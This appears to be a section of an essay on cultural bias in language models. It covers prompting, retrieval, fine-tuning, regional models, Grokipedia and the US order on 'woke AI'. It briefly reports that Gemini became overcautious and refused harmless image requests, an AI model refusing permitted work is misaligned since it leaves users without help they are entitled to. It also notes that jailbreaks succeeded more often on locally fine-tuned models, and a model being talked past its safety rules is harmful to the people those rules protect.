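| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
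| Says where the user is from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asks the model to answer as a local person | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asks how a local person would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but the gains were modest. GPT-5.4's distance from local opinion fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Most of the improvement was on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which seem closer to political history, remained difficult.

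The score also favours majorities. It compares one answer with a whole population's answers, and when a question's options are ordered, the middle answer gives the smallest distance. A model could therefore get the best possible score on such questions without ever expressing a dissenter's view.

Software can also write these prompts. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for wording that brought five downloadable models closer to each country's values. The program's prompts usually, but not always, did better than a simple "You are a citizen of" prompt.

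Describing the user in more detail can encourage stereotyping. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents, including their age, education, occupation and continent. With the profiles, five of the models matched the respondents' own answers more closely. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Another real member of the group would be closer than the respondent in about 50% of cases.

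Some of this is unavoidable, because the best guess about a stranger is usually the typical answer of people like them. When the researchers replaced the profiles with invented conversations that revealed the same details gradually, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%. But its answers then matched the respondents' own answers less well than when it was given no information about them.

Cultural prompting also doesn't change the default answers for people who don't use it. Asking for a typical Brazilian's view of abolition might again produce an account centred on Princess Isabel, if that is what most Brazilians learned at school.

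### Retrieving other sources

Retrieval can supply material that a model's training text lacks. When Wright and colleagues gave each model paragraphs from the top 20 Google results on a topic, the effective number of distinct claims rose on average from about 940 to about 1,600, closing roughly 30% of the gap with web search.

Retrieval helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with those from the other countries. It also helped more when the search results for a country's topics were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may have left out local pages about other countries. Searching from Brazil in Portuguese might produce better sources on Brazilian history, but they did not test this.

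Retrieval also makes an answer depend on what a search engine can find and rank. Where independent newspapers charge readers and state media don't, local searches could return more official history. Wright and colleagues add that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate search results.

### Changing the standpoint of an answer

A model with more information about a country may still write about it from an outsider's point of view. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten countries. A model judge then classified the reporter as sounding like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the American scripts and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Words such as "individualism" and "inclusion" were characteristic of the models' American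 scripts, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" of the Papua New Guinean ones.

In a preliminary test, giving GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit did not reduce the difference. The researchers then had models criticise and rewrite their own drafts, following guidelines such as avoiding assumptions and stereotypes. One version, which used separate agents for the criticism and the rewriting, reduced the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by 62.5%, averaged over the five models.

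The most elaborate version, with up to three rounds of revision, gave these results for GPT-4o on a smaller set of prompts:

| Scripts set in | Outsider before (%) | Outsider after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| China | 43.2 | 93.8 |
| Zambia | 59.1 | 97.7 |
| Papua New Guinea | 80.9 | 97.8 |

The gap narrowed because the reporter sounded like a foreigner almost everywhere, including the United States. This is more equal and may suit an encyclopedia, but it does not help a reader who wants to know how Zambians describe their own past. Each round of revision also makes an answer slower and more expensive.

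### Training on people's opinions

Further post-training can change the default itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and culture, describes CultureLLM, a project that expanded 50 survey questions into training examples for nine cultures. The resulting models did about 8% to 9% better than GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

A more targeted experiment shows a possible side effect. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models how important God is to people of different countries, ages, sexes and education levels. They compared the answers with survey data, then tuned two models on the groups each had described least accurately. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

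The five groups that the Polish model Bielik described worst were all American. Training on 1,180 examples took under 14 minutes and reduced the error for those groups by 16.8% on average. The examples contained no questions about religion, so the model had not just memorised the test answers. But its error for Chinese groups rose by 50.2% on average, and the five groups it now described worst were all Chinese. The training seems to have raised its estimates of religious belief for everyone, making them more accurate for Americans but less accurate for the mostly secular Chinese. The same method made a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, worse at describing four of its five target groups, all of them Chinese.

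The experiment measured results on only one survey question, but it shows the risk of checking only the groups developers are trying to help. The overall change across the other 58 groups was not statistically significant for either model, which hid the harm to the Chinese groups among them. The training examples also used only each group's most common answer, so they contained no disagreement within groups.

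Another approach is to ask the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, then trained a model on the result. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that researchers found the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did almost as well on a general knowledge test.

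Everyone who took part was American, so the project could not show whether public input reduces a Western skew. Running it in more countries would help, but voting favours majorities. In a vote of all Canadians, for example, Sherbert's Algonquin nation would have very little influence.

### Regional and national models

Changing the training data should have the deepest effect, and several governments and universities have built models partly for this reason. Chile launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 to combat the bias of a US-centric industry, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026). The model's training data includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, as Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the Search for AI Sovereignty* reports.

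Latam-GPT is a version of an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an independent assessment, calls this the most important fact for interpreting Latam-GPT's results. Latam-GPT's developers continued Llama's training on more than 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Meta had already used about 15 trillion, so the new text added only about 2%. It could still matter, because the model learned it last.

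Latam-GPT also depends on an American company for computing. It runs on Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide US$250,000 in credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

Latam-GPT's developers released it for download in June 2026 without benchmark scores. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that another regional model, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, did no better on questions about Latin American culture than general-purpose models such as GPT-4.1-mini. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini, when asked in Spanish, correctly answered 88.0% of questions about Spain and 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Adding Latin American text may therefore improve answers about Latin America more than adding Spanish-language text in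 general.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared national models with American ones on exam and quiz questions in six languages. The questions covered history, traditions, geography, popular culture and some general knowledge.

| Questions for | National or regional model | Its score (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
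|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| China | Qwen2-7B | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |

The Nordic and Thai models are versions of Llama 3 8B with additional local training, yet they scored slightly lower than Llama. HyperClovaX did much better than Llama, but it is much larger. Qwen is the best evidence that local data helps, because its small version beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions. But those questions came from a public test that Qwen's developers also use, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

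The additional training also weakened the models' safeguards. Attempts to bypass safety rules succeeded two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic models as on Llama.

Chae and colleagues came closest to testing historical narrative when they had models continue passages from well-known novels set in each country's past. Native speakers rated how well the continuations fitted the culture, from 1 to 5. HyperClovaX scored 4.7 in Korean, ahead of GPT-4o's 4.3, but Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.5 in Norwegian, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o. With only 15 raters across all the languages, the small Korean difference may be due to chance.

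The study did not include SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages from Singapore's national AI programme. Some versions are built on American models from Google and Meta and others on Alibaba's Qwen, so they may inherit American or Chinese choices about training data.

Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities released in 2025, is unusual because its developers trained it from scratch on data that anyone can inspect. The data covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text. This respects the owners' wishes, but it may remove independent newspapers while leaving official sources in place.

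No published study appears to have tested whether Latam-GPT, SEA-LION or Apertus produces different accounts of history from the leading American models. Latam-GPT would be convenient to test first because its developers built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers could ask both models the same questions about abolition and the strike in Salvador, and any consistent difference would have to come from what the developers did to Meta's model.

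Training a model on text in a local language may not reduce its Western bias much if the text repeats Western ideas. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research in which even models trained only on Arabic showed Western biases. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment in which a model tuned on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms matched those norms better than one tuned on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. The content of the training text may therefore affect a model's values more than the language it is written in.

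Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, argues that societies which do not digitise their archives and govern their own training data leave others to decide what AI systems learn about them. But governments can use control over training data to favour official history. Officials also wrote or approved much of the text in court records and school textbooks like those used to train Latam-GPT.

### Two corrections that caused new problems

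In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature in August 2024.

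The original aim was reasonable, because image generators often show mostly white people when a user asks for, say, a doctor. But applying the same correction to images of the past can hide the exclusion that critics want people to remember. A racially diverse Nazi army, for example, makes the regime look less racist than it was. As with Bielik, the correction helped in some cases but did harm when the model applied it too broadly.

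xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia, in October 2025. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. Readers can suggest changes to Grok's articles but cannot make them directly.

A second encyclopedia could give readers a wider choice of accounts, but a 2025 comparison by the researchers Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia. Articles on controversial subjects differed more. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it cited sites such as Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront dozens of times.

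Wikipedia's coverage is uneven, but editors argue about it in public and anyone can join in. The company that controls the model behind Grokipedia also controls the rules for changing its articles. Grokipedia can also influence other companies' products. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited it in some answers.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders, an apparent reference to Gemini.

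The order sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

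The order covers government purchases, not what companies offer the public, though a company may prefer to train one model for both. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It also asked them to require compliance in their contracts and to get information from suppliers about how their models work and how users can report problems.

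Supporters can point out that the first condition would rule out pictures like Gemini's and that few historians would object to accuracy or to acknowledging uncertainty. Disclosing the judgements built into a model also seems better than hiding them.

But the order calls only one side's ideas dogma. Its description of DEI includes systemic racism, a concept many historians use to explain slavery and its aftermath. A cautious supplier trying to keep its model neutral might train it to avoid the concept even when describing those historians' work, which would marginalise their views.

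The order would also do little about the unintended omissions that concern McKenna and Tshuma, because its neutrality condition targets judgements that developers build in intentionally.

### What would a neutral answer look like?

People who want neutral models disagree about what neutrality means. Some want one balanced answer for everyone, some want several accounts with their sources, and others want answers that suit the user's country. Each approach affects dissenting voices differently.

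A single balanced answer gives people in every country the same facts. A student in Beijing and one in Boston would both read about the killings around Tiananmen Square and about Liu Xiaobo. Outsiders can also test one standard answer more easily than dozens of local ones. But if each view gets space in proportion to its published support, the answer would probably represent famous dissidents well but underrepresent people whose views were never published.

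Presenting several attributed accounts makes the disagreement visible, but it also lengthens answers and risks false balance. Models can do this, as the experiment on Vlad the Impaler's night attack showed, though they may need an explicit instruction. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which goes further by letting users choose among 11 versions of a model, each tuned to a different geographical, political, gender or age group.

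An answer that contrasts "the Greek view" of 1922 with "the Turkish view" treats each nation as if it had one opinion. It appears to include both sides but leaves out Greek and Turkish historians who challenge their own country's account. Attributing claims to particular historians, governments or communities would allow the answer to include them.

The strongest reason for adapting answers to the user's country is that the present default is not neutral either. A Jordanian who asks for family advice may have little use for an answer based on Nordic values. Local examples can also make history easier to follow, and a Brazilian student may reasonably expect an account of slavery to mention Palmares. But an exile, a tourist and a supporter of the government may all ask in Persian, and Wedgwood and colleagues question whether anything about a person's values can be inferred from the language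 they use.

Adapting the account itself is the most dangerous option for dissidents. Models already do this to some extent unprompted. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, answers in different languages agreed almost perfectly about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. But answers in Hungarian often departed from the consensus on the population history of Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War. Deliberately fitting answers to each country would increase such differences, and where the press is censored, it could give a dissident the government's version in the name of cultural respect.

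Developers could have a model choose local examples and explain terms the reader may not know, while keeping the documented facts and the range of interpretations the same everywhere. When describing the end of slavery in Brazil, for instance, the model could explain who Princess Isabel was to an American but not to a Brazilian, and tell both about the enslaved people who walked off the plantations.
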